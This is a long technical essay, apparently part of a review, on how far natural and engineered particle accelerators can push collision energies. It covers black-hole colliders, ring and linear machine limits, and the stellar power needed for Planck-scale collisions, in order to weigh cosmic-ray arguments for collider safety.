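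Direct tests of the link between size and energy come from much smaller accelerators. In June 2026 Savvas Raptis and colleagues published observations in *Nature* from NASA's Juno spacecraft, which had passed through the region ahead of Jupiter's bow shock, where the solar wind runs into the planet's magnetic field. *What Jupiter's bow shock tells us about the most powerful accelerators*, an account by members of the team, describes a short-lived structure of turbulent plasma that Juno met there on 1 October 2023. The structure was several Jupiter radii across and contained electrons with energies above a million electronvolts. The flux of energetic electrons inside it was several times higher than at the shock itself a few hours later.

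Such transients are larger at larger shocks. The team combined this one with observations from Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn to get a scaling law that relates the maximum particle energy to the size of a shock's transients, and so to the size of the shock. Extended to the supernova remnant SN 1006, the law gave a maximum of about 100 TeV, close to the value astronomers infer from the remnant's gamma rays.

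NASA's summary of the work suggests that the same process may operate across the universe. Nature Asia's *Observations of electron acceleration in Jupiter's magnetic field* (2026) notes, however, that applying the law to distant shocks requires assumptions beyond direct measurement. The agreement over such a large jump in scale is impressive and supports the idea that size sets the limit. But 100 TeV (10^14 eV) is only a ten-millionth of the supposed ceiling of 10^21 eV, so the result can't confirm that any object reaches that ceiling.

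### Spinning black holes as colliders

Gravity might get around the Hillas limit, since it can accelerate particles without a magnetic field. *Kerr Black Holes as Particle Accelerators to Arbitrarily High Energy* (Bañados, Silk and West, 2009) considers two particles that fall from rest far away and collide just outside a black hole's horizon, the surface that nothing inside can escape. If the hole doesn't spin, √s is at most 2√5 times the mass of one particle, or about 4 GeV for protons, however massive the hole is, but √s has no upper limit if the hole spins at the maximum rate that general relativity allows.

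The unlimited energy requires one particle to have a critical amount of angular momentum. It then spirals ever closer to the horizon without crossing it, and in the limit it moves at the speed of light relative to anything that falls straight in. Jacobson and Sotiriou (2009), in *Spinning Black Holes as Particle Accelerators*, point out that getting there takes an infinite time, and that for a hole whose spin falls short of the maximum by a small fraction ε,

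√s_max ≈ 4.06 m ε^(-1/4).

Because of the fourth root, collision energy rises very slowly as a black hole's spin approaches the theoretical maximum. A standard argument about how black holes gain spin from infalling gas limits them to 99.8% of that maximum, where √s is about 20 particle masses. For protons that is 19 GeV, compared with 14,000 GeV at the LHC. Matching the LHC would take a spin within about five parts in 10^15 of the theoretical maximum.

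Berti, Cardoso and colleagues (2009) added in *Comment on "Kerr Black Holes as Particle Accelerators to Arbitrarily High Energy"* that a particle on such an orbit loses energy to gravitational waves, and that the collisions themselves slow the hole's spin. Even if a hole of 100 solar masses somehow had exactly the maximum spin, absorbing a single pair of colliding electrons would slow its spin enough to rule out any further collision at the Planck energy.

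Later papers have looked for ways around these objections. Liberati, Pfeifer and Relancio (2021), in *Exploring black holes as particle accelerators*, found that a black hole with less than maximal spin could produce collisions of 10^14 to 10^16 GeV if one of the two particles was already very close to the horizon and had almost no energy. It is an open question whether particles get there naturally.

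Mummery and Silk (2025), in *Black hole supercolliders*, describe a more natural supply of particles. When a new disk of gas forms around an old black hole, it may well rotate against the hole's spin, and its inner edge is then about nine times as far out as the horizon of a fast-spinning hole. Gas that plunges from there accelerates over a long distance, and may collide at tens to hundreds of TeV with particles falling in from elsewhere. Silk also co-wrote the 2009 proposal, and the new version is much more modest. It makes a good case that the particles would be there, but the collisions still require an almost exactly maximal spin. If the coefficient in Jacobson and Sotiriou's formula is roughly right for this arrangement too, a 100 TeV collision between protons requires ε of around 2×10^-18, and no measurement of a black hole's spin is remotely that precise. Mummery and Silk suggest that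 a neutrino of 2.2×10^17 eV, detected by the KM3NeT telescope, might have come from such a collision, but they call the idea speculative.

These collisions would be hard to confirm by observation. In *Black Holes are neither Particle Accelerators nor Dark Matter Probes*, McWilliams (2012) argues that light from the most energetic collisions either falls into the black hole or reaches us with less than a hundredth of the original particles' rest energy. McWilliams also argues that the target area for a Planck-energy collision is so small that particles packed densely enough to collide would already have collapsed into the hole.

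Astronomers have observed spinning black holes, but none of these high-energy collisions. The collisions would resemble a collider's, since two ordinary particles meet in near-empty space. But a strangelet or microscopic black hole made so close to the horizon would almost certainly fall in, so we could not learn from it what one would do to the Earth. A vacuum bubble could in principle escape, because it would start outside the horizon and expand at nearly the speed of light.

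### Relics of the early universe

The proportions of hydrogen, helium and other light elements are excellent evidence that the early universe was hot. They match those expected from a universe that once had a temperature of about ten billion degrees, or roughly 0.001 GeV per particle. That is far below LHC energies, and the evidence for higher temperatures is much less direct. Some theories of the first moments allow 10^15 GeV per particle, while in others the universe starts far cooler.

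If the temperature did reach 10^12 GeV, each of the roughly 10^89 particles in the region we can now see would have collided at about that energy at least once. Those collisions would outnumber the open-space cosmic-ray collisions above 10^11 GeV by a factor of about 10^86. But they would have happened in a dense, hot plasma, whereas a collider's beams meet in cold, empty space. Strumia explains that heat changes the energy of the Higgs field in a way that helps hold the field in its present state, which makes vacuum decay less likely. A hot plasma would also probably destroy strangelets. The universe's survival of a hot early period is therefore weaker evidence that a collider is safe than the same number of collisions in cold, empty space would be.

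Cosmic strings are hypothetical thread-like defects that could have formed as the universe cooled and its fields settled differently in neighbouring regions. Strings, and other relics such as magnetic monopoles or very heavy particles, might release particles with energies up to the Planck energy. Nobody has observed any of these relics, and Lacki notes that existing data tightly constrain how many of the most energetic cosmic rays could come from them. Most of the particles they released would also hit gas at rest, and even a proton at the Planck energy would then collide at a √s of only about 5×10^9 GeV. Matching a collider's head-on collisions above that energy would require two such particles to hit each other.

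Primordial black holes, if they exist, formed from dense patches in the early universe and could be far lighter than a star. In Hawking's theory, a black hole gets hotter as it shrinks. A hole that has shrunk to about a kilogram has a temperature of around 10^10 GeV and less than 10^-16 seconds left, during which its temperature should approach the Planck energy. Astronomers have looked for the resulting flashes of gamma rays and found none. Strumia concludes that these holes would be very unlikely to trigger vacuum decay, though he acknowledges that published calculations disagree. In any case, the holes are a poor match for a collider, because they send particles outward from a region of extremely curved space rather than colliding them.

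Enormous numbers of possible collisions can't make up for doubt about whether they happened. Suppose that a natural process has a probability p of being real and of matching a proposed machine in every respect that matters, and that it would already have caused visible damage if the machine's collisions were dangerous. If q is the probability of danger before taking this process into account, the absence of damage lowers it to

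q(1 − p) / (1 − pq),

or about q(1 − p) when q is small. A process that is 90% likely to be real therefore reduces the estimated danger about tenfold, whether it would have produced 10^10 collisions or 10^59. One with a 1% chance of being real reduces it by only 1%. An unobserved natural process can support a safety case only as far as physicists have established that it exists.

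## How much energy an accelerator of a given size can give a particle

The most energetic head-on collisions in nature reach 10^10 GeV on the cautious estimate and 10^11 GeV on the higher one. To exceed these energies, a collider with two equal beams has to give each particle more than 5×10^9 or 5×10^10 GeV, respectively. Only electric fields can do this, because a magnetic field bends a particle's path without adding energy. In a ring, magnets bring the particle back through the same electric field repeatedly, whereas a straight machine has to be long because the particle passes through each stretch of field only once. Of the 31 colliders that have operated, 30 were rings (Shiltsev 2023, *Ultimate Colliders*).

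### Why a bigger ring gains so little

The magnets would not be the problem. A ring of radius R (in kilometres) with a magnetic field B (in tesla) can hold protons of up to

E = 0.3 B R TeV.

The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla. A ring of them along the Earth's orbit, with a radius of one astronomical unit (AU), or 150 million kilometres, could hold protons with energies up to 3.7×10^11 GeV.

Long before that, however, the protons would radiate their energy away. In one turn of the ring this synchrotron radiation, which also limits natural accelerators, costs a particle

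U = (4π/3) α ħc γ⁴ / R.

Here γ is the particle's energy divided by its rest energy, α is about 1/137 and measures the strength of electromagnetism, and ħc is about 2×10^-16 GeV metres. In the LHC the loss comes to roughly 7,000 electronvolts per turn, a billionth of the proton's energy. But doubling the energy multiplies the loss by 16. A natural place to draw the limit is where a particle of rest energy m would lose all its energy in a single turn:

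E = m (3mR / 4πα ħc)^(1/3).

For protons in a ring the size of the Earth's orbit, this gives 2.7×10^9 GeV per beam, or about 5×10^9 GeV per collision. This is half the cautious estimate of the highest energy reached in natural head-on collisions, and a twentieth of the higher estimate. *Ultimate Limit of Future Colliders* (2022) uses the same cube-root rule and gives a limit of 10 million GeV for a ring of 10 km radius, which scales up to 2.5×10^9 GeV for the Earth's orbit.

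The maximum energy grows as the cube root of the ring's radius, so a ring of 100 AU would reach only 4.6 times the energy of a ring of 1 AU. Collisions at 10^10 GeV require a radius of 6.5 AU, somewhat beyond Jupiter's orbit, and collisions at 10^11 GeV require 6,500 AU, about a tenth of a light year. The limit also scales with particle mass as m^(4/3), so electrons in a ring the size of Earth's orbit would reach only 120 TeV. Iron nuclei radiate more than protons, so each nucleon would get less than half the energy of a lone proton.

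The limit is not strict, because a builder could keep replacing the lost energy. At 2.7×10^9 GeV this takes an average of only 3 million volts per metre around the ring, a tenth of what good superconducting cavities provide. To go much higher, the builder would have to fill the whole circumference with cavities, and the ring would lose its one advantage. If the ring were filled with devices that supply 10^11 volts per metre, the protons would level off at about 4×10^10 GeV. The same devices laid end to end in a straight line would take them to 9×10^13 GeV.

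Designers of electron colliders have already reached this point. *Introduction to Particle Accelerators and their Limitations* (2020) concludes that electron rings will soon be too large to afford, that future machines should be straight, and that the critical factor will then be how much energy they can supply per metre.

### Gradient times length

The energy gained per metre is the accelerating gradient G, in volts per metre for a particle with the charge of a proton. Over a length L the particle gains

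E = e G L,

where e is its charge. Shiltsev puts the best gradients in metal cavities at about 31.5 million volts per metre if the cavities are superconducting and about 100 million if they are not. Experiments with plasma, or ionized gas, have reached around 10^10. In these a laser pulse or a bunch of particles drives through the plasma and pushes its electrons aside, and particles travelling behind gain energy from the strong electric field in the wake.

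Brooks (2018), in *Potential and Issues for Future Accelerators and Ultimate Colliders*, gives 10^11 volts per metre as the top of the range for laser-driven plasma, and cites a proposal to reach 2×10^12 with a large number of synchronized fibre lasers. The final limit is the Schwinger field, about 1.3×10^18 volts per metre, at which empty space breaks down into pairs of electrons and positrons. Stronger fields exist, but over distances much smaller than an atom. For example, an alpha particle bouncing off a gold nucleus encounters a field of 5×10^19 volts per metre.

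Multiplying these gradients by two lengths gives the energy of each beam. The collision energy is twice as high.

| Gradient (V/m) | Status | Per beam, 1 AU | Per beam, 100 AU | Length to give one particle the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | best metal cavities | 1.5×10^10 GeV | 1.5×10^12 GeV | 13,000 light years |
| 10^11 | top of the range for laser-driven plasma | 1.5×10^13 GeV | 1.5×10^15 GeV | 13 light years |
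| 2×10^12 | proposed | 3×10^14 GeV | 3×10^16 GeV | 0.6 light years |
| 1.3×10^18 | Schwinger field | 2×10^20 GeV | 2×10^22 GeV | 9 million km |

Other published lengths are close to these. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* gives 10,000 light years for existing technology. Lacki finds about 10^10 metres at the Schwinger field, more than ten times the Sun's radius, and concludes that its builders must already live in space because no planet could hold it.

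The bottom row of the table matters least, because nobody knows how to maintain a Schwinger field over even a metre.

A linear collider with two arms of 3.3 AU each could reach collision energies of 10^11 GeV using metal cavities of a kind that already exists. With plasma acceleration at 10^11 volts per metre, each arm would need to be only 500,000 km long, a little more than the distance to the Moon. Matching the 2×10^12 GeV that the most powerful natural sources might reach would take 67 AU per arm with metal cavities or 10 million km with plasma. A civilization that can build across a planetary system could therefore pass the natural record without new physics, provided it can keep the beam intact over such distances.

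### Keeping the beam straight and in empty space

A particle accelerated along a perfectly straight path loses almost no energy to radiation. Even at the Schwinger field, a proton would radiate only about a billionth of the energy it gained. *Cosmic Ray Extremely Distributed Observatory* (2020) finds that electromagnetic acceleration in nature becomes hard beyond about 3×10^22 eV, but it exempts straight accelerators from its limits because their radiation losses are so small.

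Real paths are never perfectly straight. On a curve of radius ρ, the loss per metre is

(2/3) α ħc γ⁴ / ρ²,

and it has to stay below the gradient. At the far end of a 1 AU machine with 10^11 volts per metre, ρ must be at least 2.6 light years. A single gentle bow is harmless, since the middle of the machine could be 110 km out of line. Short wobbles are much worse. A proton that weaves from side to side every 1,000 km can stray by only about a micrometre, and one that weaves every kilometre by only 10^-12 metres, a hundredth of the width of an atom. For electrons of the same energy the tolerance is 3 million times tighter. *Crystal Ball* (2015) expects electrons to become impractical above about 10 TeV because of the radiation they give off as magnets focus them, which leaves protons and muons.

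Aligning a 1 AU machine to within a micrometre in 1,000 km would break no known law of physics, but it would be an enormous extension of existing techniques. Brooks notes that the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO has measured changes in length of about 10^-18 metres and that its active suspension works to about 2×10^-13 metres, but LIGO does this over only a few kilometres.

Plasma can also get in the beam's way. A field of 10^11 volts per metre requires a plasma with about 10^18 electrons per cubic centimetre, and as many protons if the gas is hydrogen. With a cross-section of 10^-25 square centimetres, a beam proton would hit one of those protons about every 100 km, after gaining only 10^7 GeV. The beam therefore needs a nearly empty channel through the plasma. Over 1 AU, the channel could contain up to about 10^12 protons per cubic centimetre, far more than interplanetary space does.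 *Introduction to Particle Accelerators* also lists efficiency, beam quality and repetition rate as unsolved problems for plasma machines, whose cells are so far only centimetres long. A 1 AU machine would need more than a trillion 10 cm cells in a row. The plasma figures are therefore an extrapolation, and the figures for metal cavities are the safer guide to what is possible.

### The case that the Planck energy is out of reach

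The Planck energy is still a million times higher than 10^13 GeV, and some physicists have suspected that it cannot be reached. Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* (1997), start with a thought experiment. An accelerator that brings a proton to γ = 11 sits inside a larger one that brings the whole device to γ = 11, and so on, for nineteen levels. The proton ends up above the Planck energy, and relativity gives no reason why the outermost accelerator should fail because of a single proton at the centre. If the Planck energy is unattainable, it must be because every actual design is too large, too fragile or too heavy. Casher and Nussinov examine the candidate designs one at a time.

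Light pressure is too weak, because a particle near light speed almost keeps pace with the light that pushes it. Even with a laser at the breakdown field of empty space, an electron's energy grows only as the cube root of the distance, to about 25 TeV after 1 AU and 2×10^9 GeV after crossing the visible universe. A proton ring with a radius of 10^26 metres, roughly the distance light has travelled since the Big Bang, stops at about 2×10^14 GeV. (Casher and Nussinov give 4×10^13, but a numerical factor in their formula is upside down.)

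The physicist William Unruh proposed an accelerator in which two black holes circle two heavier ones. A neutral particle loops around the smaller pair, gaining energy each time it swings around a hole that is moving towards it. It would need at least 54 such kicks. Any error in aim grows at least tenfold with each kick, so the first aim would have to be accurate to one part in 10^50, which quantum uncertainty forbids. An earlier paper by Casher and Nussinov, *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy Accelerators* (1995), considers colliding particles in pairs over many rounds, with the faster particle of each pair going through to the next round. This would take about 10^84 particles, more than the observable universe contains.

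One of the refutations is wrong. Casher and Nussinov calculate that bringing a 100 kg laboratory to γ = 10 by rocket would take 10^17 solar masses, even with pure light as exhaust. Their momentum balance omits the forward momentum the fuel already has. The standard relativistic rocket equation gives a starting mass of γ + √(γ² − 1), or about 20, times the final mass, so two tonnes would be enough. A particle fired forwards from the moving laboratory would have about 20 times as much energy for an observer at rest as it has in the laboratory's frame. The rocket would still have to convert its fuel entirely into a beam of light, which is far beyond present technology.

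Their strongest general argument concerns gravity. Suppose that a field B fills a region of size R in all three directions. It can give a particle of unit charge an energy of at most about eBR. The energy stored in the field is about B²R³, and if this exceeds roughly Rc⁴/G, where G is now Newton's constant, the region collapses into a black hole. The product BR therefore has a maximum that is the same for every size of machine, and the particle's energy cannot exceed

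√α × E_Planck ≈ 10^27 eV,

or 10^18 GeV, about a twelfth of the Planck energy.

This limit holds for a machine as wide as it is long. Lacki points out that a field confined to a thin tube might escape it, and a calculation supports this. A tube one metre wide and 13 light years long, filled with a field of 10^11 volts per metre, stores about 4×10^27 joules. The Sun emits that much energy in 11 seconds. Its mass equivalent is about 50 million tonnes, far too little to make a black hole 13 light years across.

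Radiation losses lower the maximum energy that natural accelerators can give a particle. In *Upper Bound on the Energy of Particles and Their Secondary Neutrinos*, Thompson and Lacki (2011) combined these losses with the Hillas limit to calculate the highest energy a particle could reach in a shock wave. They assumed that the shock's source had the greatest power that general relativity seems to allow, about 3.6×10^52 watts. Protons reach about 10^23 eV if the source varies as quickly as the largest black holes can, and 10^24 eV under the most favourable conditions for a shock that spreads in all directions. Reaching 10^27 eV requires a flow confined to less than a trillionth of a steradian, and Thompson and Lacki doubt that any real object produces one.

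*Constraints on the Extremely High-Energy Cosmic Ray Accelerators from Classical Electrodynamics* adds that particles following smooth magnetic field lines still radiate, because the lines curve. These are good reasons to expect no Planck-energy particles from nature, but they don't apply to a builder who can lay out a straight field.

Casher and Nussinov considered straight machines. They assume that solid walls have to support the field, which limits the gradient to about 10^10 volts per metre and makes the machine roughly 100 light years long. Near the Planck energy, the particle's own electric field would also create electron-positron pairs in the walls. To limit the energy lost this way, the pipe would have to be 1,000 km wide, with walls equally thick, and weigh as much as 20,000 Suns. The particle's course could not be corrected on the way, because a light signal sent ahead from one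 station would reach the next only just before the particle did.

Existing accelerators steer particles without sending any signals, because their focusing fields automatically push a stray particle back towards the axis. But the particle then wobbles, and this makes the argument stronger than it was in its original form. That version allowed a wobble of about 10^-11 metres over 1,000 km, which is only small enough to prevent the particle from losing all its energy in one wobble. For the particle to gain more energy than it loses, even at 10^11 volts per metre, the wobble has to stay near 10^-18 metres, a thousandth of the width of a proton. LIGO can detect a movement that small, but keeping a beam within that limit for 13 light years would be much harder.

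Casher and Nussinov also speculate that, in every accelerator, the time needed grows as the cube of γ. If so, a machine of 1 AU could give a proton only about 10^9 GeV, which is below the cosmic-ray record, and every figure in the table would be too high, including those for today's cavities. However, they derived the rule for particles pushed by light, and they admit that the case of an electric field set up in advance is less clear. In their 1995 paper, they also leave open the possibility that someone will find a design they missed.

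### Lacki's reply and the remaining loopholes

Lacki replies that Casher and Nussinov have to assume that large amounts of matter never move at very nearly the speed of light. Astronomers now have strong evidence that it does. Gamma-ray bursts, the brightest explosions known, throw out material with γ of about 100 to 1,000. If a particle travels forwards inside the fastest of these flows, and someone moving with the flow measures its energy as 6×10^15 GeV, we would measure the Planck energy. This assumes that relativity holds at such energies. *Planck-scale Lorentz violation constrained by Ultra-High-Energy Cosmic Rays* (2009) supports this assumption, finding that any breakdown for protons and pions must set in well above the Planck scale.

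The reply refutes the idea that no particle can ever have the Planck energy, but one such particle isn't enough to bring √s to the Planck energy. For two particles that meet head-on with unequal energies, √s is about 2√(E₁E₂). If a particle with the Planck energy hit a cosmic-ray proton of 320 EeV head-on, √s would be about 4×10^15 GeV, or one three-thousandth of the Planck energy. Lacki points out that a collision at the full Planck energy takes two opposing beams. Casher and Nussinov see no obstacle to this in principle, because anyone who can build one such accelerator can build two and point them at each other.

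Besides thin tubes and moving machines, Lacki mentions particles with a greater charge, which would gain more energy from the same field. Hebecker (2013), in *AdS/CFT for Accelerator Physics*, suggests heavier particles. Nobody has found a stable charged particle of about 1 TeV, but if a collider discovered one, a ring could store these particles instead of protons. In a ring the size of the Earth's orbit, they would reach 3×10^13 GeV, about 10,000 times the limit for protons, before losing all their energy in a single turn. Collisions at that energy might produce something heavier still, which could be used in the same way. Hebecker also assumes that a straight collider could reach the Planck energy if gravity played no part, and looks for the fundamental limit in the small share of the beams' energy that would go into making heavy particles.

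No known law seems to rule out a collision at the Planck energy, but it would be hard to fit the accelerator inside a planetary system. Two arms of 100 AU would need about 4×10^14 volts per metre, 200 times the gradient of the most ambitious proposal in the table. Brooks lists one laser with a peak field of 10^15 volts per metre, but only briefly and at a tiny focus. Lacki estimates that a Planck accelerator made of ordinary atoms would be several thousand AU wide, because stronger fields would deform the atoms. Unless extreme fields can be kept away from all solid matter, a machine within 100 AU is more likely to reach between 10^12 and 10^17 GeV.

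### What accelerator physicists expect to build

Collider designers, who have to consider money and electricity, expect far lower energies. The largest proposals Shiltsev lists are proton rings of 91 and 100 km, with collision energies of 100 and 125 TeV. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics (2018)* estimates that the 91 km ring would emit about 5 megawatts of synchrotron radiation inside magnets that have to stay extremely cold, and that this heat would dominate the machine's power consumption. Electrons in the same tunnel would reach only about 400 GeV.

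*Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* estimates that proton rings become unworkable at a few hundred TeV, while *Crystal Ball* puts the limit at 100 TeV and suggests linear machines for 300 to 1,000 TeV. In a 91 km ring, protons would not radiate away all their energy in one turn until each beam exceeded 10,000 TeV, so on Earth the cost of the radiation limits designers to energies about a hundred times lower than the physical limit. After reviewing proposals for the far future, Shiltsev thinks colliders could approach or exceed 1,000 TeV, but only if physicists accept far fewer collisions.

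That energy is a ten-thousandth of even the cautious estimate for natural head-on collisions. It is still higher than the most energetic cosmic ray on record could have reached by hitting a proton at rest, even if that cosmic ray was itself a proton. The safety argument for a collider at the upper end of what these physicists foresee would already have to rely on cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, because those that strike the Earth or the Moon would no longer match the collider's energy.

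## How many collisions the power of a star can pay for

A straight collider a few AU long could match the most energetic head-on collisions in nature. Hard collisions get rarer as the energy rises, but the glancing collisions that drain the beams do not, so whether the collider could also produce more hard collisions than nature has depends on its power supply.

### Why most collisions are wasted

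Lacki puts the cross-section for a hard collision at

σ_hard ≈ 4π(ħc)² / s,

provided the force involved acts at full strength. This is about 12.6 times the plain 1/s behind the earlier counts of cosmic-ray collisions, so any comparison has to use the same version on both sides. At the Planck energy it comes to 3.3×10^-65 square centimetres. To expect a single event with so small a target, a collider would have to deliver about 10^24 times as many chances to collide as the LHC had by 2015.

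Glancing collisions become more likely as energy rises, because a fast proton carries a cloud of low-energy gluons that spreads. *New experimental evidence that the proton develops asymptotically into a black disk* (2012) fits collider data with a cross-section that at high enough energies grows as the square of the logarithm of s, as it would if the proton were an opaque disc whose radius grows with the logarithm of its energy. Shiltsev puts the cross-section for all collisions at about 10^-25 square centimetres at 1 TeV and 3×10^-25 at 1,000 TeV. The cross-section for hard collisions falls by a factor of a million over that range.

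Cosmic-ray data confirm the slow growth of the proton cross-section somewhat beyond LHC energies. Protons with a larger cross-section collide sooner in the atmosphere, so shower depths depend on both the cross-section and the mixture of nuclei in the cosmic rays. Earlier analyses had to assume that protons dominate the deepest showers. Tkachenko (2025), in *Measurement of the Inelastic Proton-Proton Cross-Section at √s ≥ 40 TeV*, fitted the mixture and the cross-section together using Auger data and found that the cross-section agreed well with extrapolations from accelerators. *Probing hadronic interactions at the 100 TeV scale* (2025) reports a best-fit cross-section of 0.97 times the model's value, with a systematic error of around 20%, for cosmic rays of 10 EeV, which make collisions of about 137 TeV.

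Nobody has measured the cross-section at higher energies, and Lacki notes that theorists dispute how large the logarithmic term is. If the LHC's value of 8.1×10^-26 square centimetres keeps growing as the squared logarithm of the energy, it reaches about 6×10^-25 at 10^11 GeV and 2×10^-24 at the Planck energy. At the Planck energy, only about one proton collision in 10^41 would then be hard.

Wasted collisions already limit the LHC. *Accelerator Physics of Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2025) reports that up to 50 of them happen each time two bunches of protons cross, and that they are the main reason the LHC's luminosity decays over about eight hours.

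### The energy cost of one hard collision

For every hard collision, a collider makes σ_any/σ_hard collisions of all kinds, where σ_any is the cross-section for any collision at all. Each of these turns a fraction κ of the collision energy into debris. The minimum energy cost of one hard event is therefore

C = κ √s × σ_any / σ_hard.

Lacki assumes κ is 0.1. C grows as the cube of the collision energy, because 1/σ_hard grows as the square of that energy and each wasted collision uses an amount of energy proportional to it. If σ_any also grows, C grows slightly faster.

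The same cubic dependence on energy appears when designers start from the electricity supply. Shiltsev shows that luminosity at fixed beam power falls at least as fast as 1/E unless the beams improve in some other way. Bai, Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2022), in *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders*, set a luminosity target that rises as E², from 10^35 per square centimetre per second at 10 TeV. The ratio of the target luminosity to what fixed power can deliver therefore grows at least as fast as E³.

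At the Planck energy, one hard proton collision costs about 10^49 joules, which is the energy equivalent of 70 solar masses. Other beams waste less:

| Beams | σ_any at the Planck energy (cm²) | Minimum cost of one hard event (solar masses) | Years of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two proton beams | 2×10^-24 | 70 | 10^15 |
| Two electron beams | 1.5×10^-24 | 50 | 7×10^14 |
| Protons and photons | 7×10^-27 | 0.2 | 3×10^12 |
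| Two photon beams | 2×10^-29 | 0.0007 | 10^10 |
| Two neutrino beams | 7×10^-35 | 2×10^-9 | 30,000 |

Electrons need almost as much energy per Planck event as protons do, because they often create electron-positron pairs as they pass each other. Neutrinos barely interact, so few other interactions get in the way of the rare hard event, and the energy needed falls to the equivalent of about a tenth of the Moon's mass. One Planck event would take the output of 100,000 Sun-like stars over their lifetimes of about 10^10 years with protons, but 30,000 years of one such star's output with neutrinos.

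The neutrino figure is much too optimistic for any machine that could be built. The formula counts only the energy of particles that collide, as if the rest could be used again. Protons in a ring can be, because they come round again, but a neutrino that misses is lost along with its energy. Neutrinos also have no electric charge, so the machine can't accelerate them directly and has to accelerate charged particles that decay into them. By Lacki's figures, a pion at the Planck energy would travel about 72,000 light years before decaying. A charmed meson, which is heavier and decays much sooner, would still travel 0.2 light years.

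### What the Sun's output buys

The cost falls steeply below the Planck energy. At 10^11 GeV one hard proton event costs about 6.5×10^24 joules, which is what humanity uses in 10,000 years and the Sun emits in a sixtieth of a second. If a civilization spent the whole output of the Sun on proton collisions at Lacki's minimum cost, it would get:

| Collision energy | Hard proton collisions |
|---|---|
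| 10^10 GeV | 60,000 a second |
| 10^11 GeV | 60 a second |
| 10^12 GeV | 5,000 a day |
| 10^13 GeV | 5 a day |
| 10^14 GeV | 2 a year |
| 10^15 GeV | one in 500 years |
| 10^16 GeV | one in 500,000 years |

These rates all use the Planck-energy value of σ_any, which is probably about three times too high at 10^11 GeV, so the true rate there could be nearer 200 a second. The energies are those of whole protons. By Shiltsev's rule of thumb, the constituents that collide have about a seventh of the proton collision energy, so getting them to a given energy takes 7³, or about 340, times as much power. This affects what the machine can discover, but not how it compares with cosmic-ray protons of the same energy, because their constituents share the energy in the same way.

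At energies of about 10^15 GeV and above, a collider is limited more by its power than by its size. A machine 100 AU long might give protons that much energy, but its builders would wait centuries for each hard collision.

At 10^11 GeV, however, a machine powered by one star could match the estimated number of hard cosmic-ray collisions in our past light cone in under an hour. That estimate is about 10^3, but it rises to about 10^4 with Lacki's larger cross-section, and the cruder formula that Strumia also uses gives 1.6×10^5. At 60 collisions a second, the machine passes 10^4 in three minutes and 1.6×10^5 in about 45. Matching the number of glancing collisions takes just as long, because the cross-section cancels. At 10^10 GeV, if a tenth of the cosmic rays are protons, the machine needs between two hours and a day.

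After three minutes at 10^11 GeV, the cosmic-ray argument's upper limit on the machine's total risk, n/N, reaches 1, so the argument no longer constrains that risk.

The LHC uses roughly 200,000 times the minimum power its collisions require. At its record luminosity, 2.6×10^34 per square centimetre per second, the collisions in its two main detectors use about 900 watts by Lacki's accounting, while CERN draws about 200 million watts. A star-powered machine that was equally inefficient would still make about one hard collision an hour at 10^11 GeV, and would match nature's 10^4 in a little over a year.

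A straight machine might do much better than that. Its protons cross only once, so it has to make most of them collide then or recover their energy afterwards. A bunch of 1.2×10^11 protons, about the number in an LHC bunch, would be dense enough if the machine squeezed it to about five nanometres across. Even if the machine recovered none of the protons' energy, it would then use only ten times the minimum energy.

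### How much the sources could add

All of this assumes that cosmic rays are spread evenly. Crowding near their sources would lengthen the times in proportion to the source enhancement factor. Starting from 10^4 collisions at 10^11 GeV and a machine that makes 60 a second, the times are:

| Source enhancement factor | Time for the machine to match nature |
|---|---|
| 1 (even spread) | 3 minutes |
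| 10^6 | 5 years |
| 10^9 | 5,000 years |
| 10^15 | 5 billion years |
| 10^20 | 5×10^14 years |

If the factor is 10^20, the machine would need about 40,000 times the age of the universe to match the natural number of collisions. The factor runs from 10^6 to 10^59 on Strumia's figures, or from 1 to about 3×10^19 if particles leave their sources. Even in the lower range, the machine would pass the natural total within minutes if the factor is 1, but one star could never reach it by this method at the upper limit. Nobody has measured the factor, so we don't yet know whether the natural record covers the machine's event rate.

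One candidate for a crowded source is a blazar, an active galaxy with a jet that points almost directly at us. Galanti (2026), in *Cosmic Colliders in Binary Blazars Probing Ultra-High-Energy Particle Physics*, considers galaxies with two jet-producing black holes about a third of a light year apart. Their jets run within 1 to 5 degrees of parallel and start to overlap a light year or two out. Parallel beams normally make poor collisions, but the protons inside each jet also move in all directions relative to the jet, so some of them meet nearly head-on. Galanti finds collision energies of up to about 10^10 GeV.

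The model's benchmark figures imply, very roughly, one hard collision at that energy every few seconds. A single system that lasted a million years would then produce thousands of times as many collisions as all of open space. A star-powered machine would need about five years to make as many.

That's a good reason to take large enhancement factors seriously, but the collision count depends on assumptions about jets that nobody has examined at this scale. The benchmark assumes 10,000 protons per cubic centimetre, a tenfold compression where the jets meet, and a proton spectrum that continues without a break to 10^10 GeV. Astronomers have recently resolved what appear to be two jets in the blazar Markarian 501, so the basic arrangement may well exist.

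Neutrinos could test the rest. Galanti calculates that the IceCube detector at the South Pole could detect them from such a system more than two billion light years away. However, most of these neutrinos would come from collisions below 5,000 GeV, and even the most energetic would come mainly from fast protons hitting slow ones, at 10^5 to 10^6 GeV. Detecting them would confirm the dense jets and perhaps the fast protons, but astronomers would still have to calculate how often two fast protons collide.

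### What tighter focusing could save

Lacki's minimum applies to beams that are wide compared with the distance at which particles interfere with each other. The cross-section for wasted proton collisions at the Planck energy corresponds to a disc about 10^-14 metres in radius. As long as the beams are wider than this, squeezing them produces more collisions per crossing but doesn't change the ratio of wasted collisions to hard ones. Squeezing them further lowers the ratio, because two particles can have at most one wasted collision per crossing, while their chance of a hard one keeps rising as the spot shrinks. Brooks takes the proton's own size, about 9×10^-16 metres, as the limit for proton beams, so protons can gain little from this. Electrons are point-like as far as anyone knows and have no such limit.

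Brooks sketches the extreme case of a machine that would make black holes small enough to test physics at the Planck energy. A black hole's radius grows in proportion to its energy. If the total energy is x times the Planck energy, the particles can have wavelengths x times longer, so each needs only 1/x of the Planck energy, and the machine needs about x² of them. In the example, two beams of 10^12 particles, with 10^13 GeV per particle, meet in a spot 2×10^-29 metres wide and form a 28-gram black hole, which evaporates almost at once. The accelerator is 10 km long and fires one pulse every two weeks, using 2.7 billion watts on average, about 13 times what CERN draws. Each pulse takes 3×10^15 joules, less than 10^-33 of the energy Lacki gives for one proton event.

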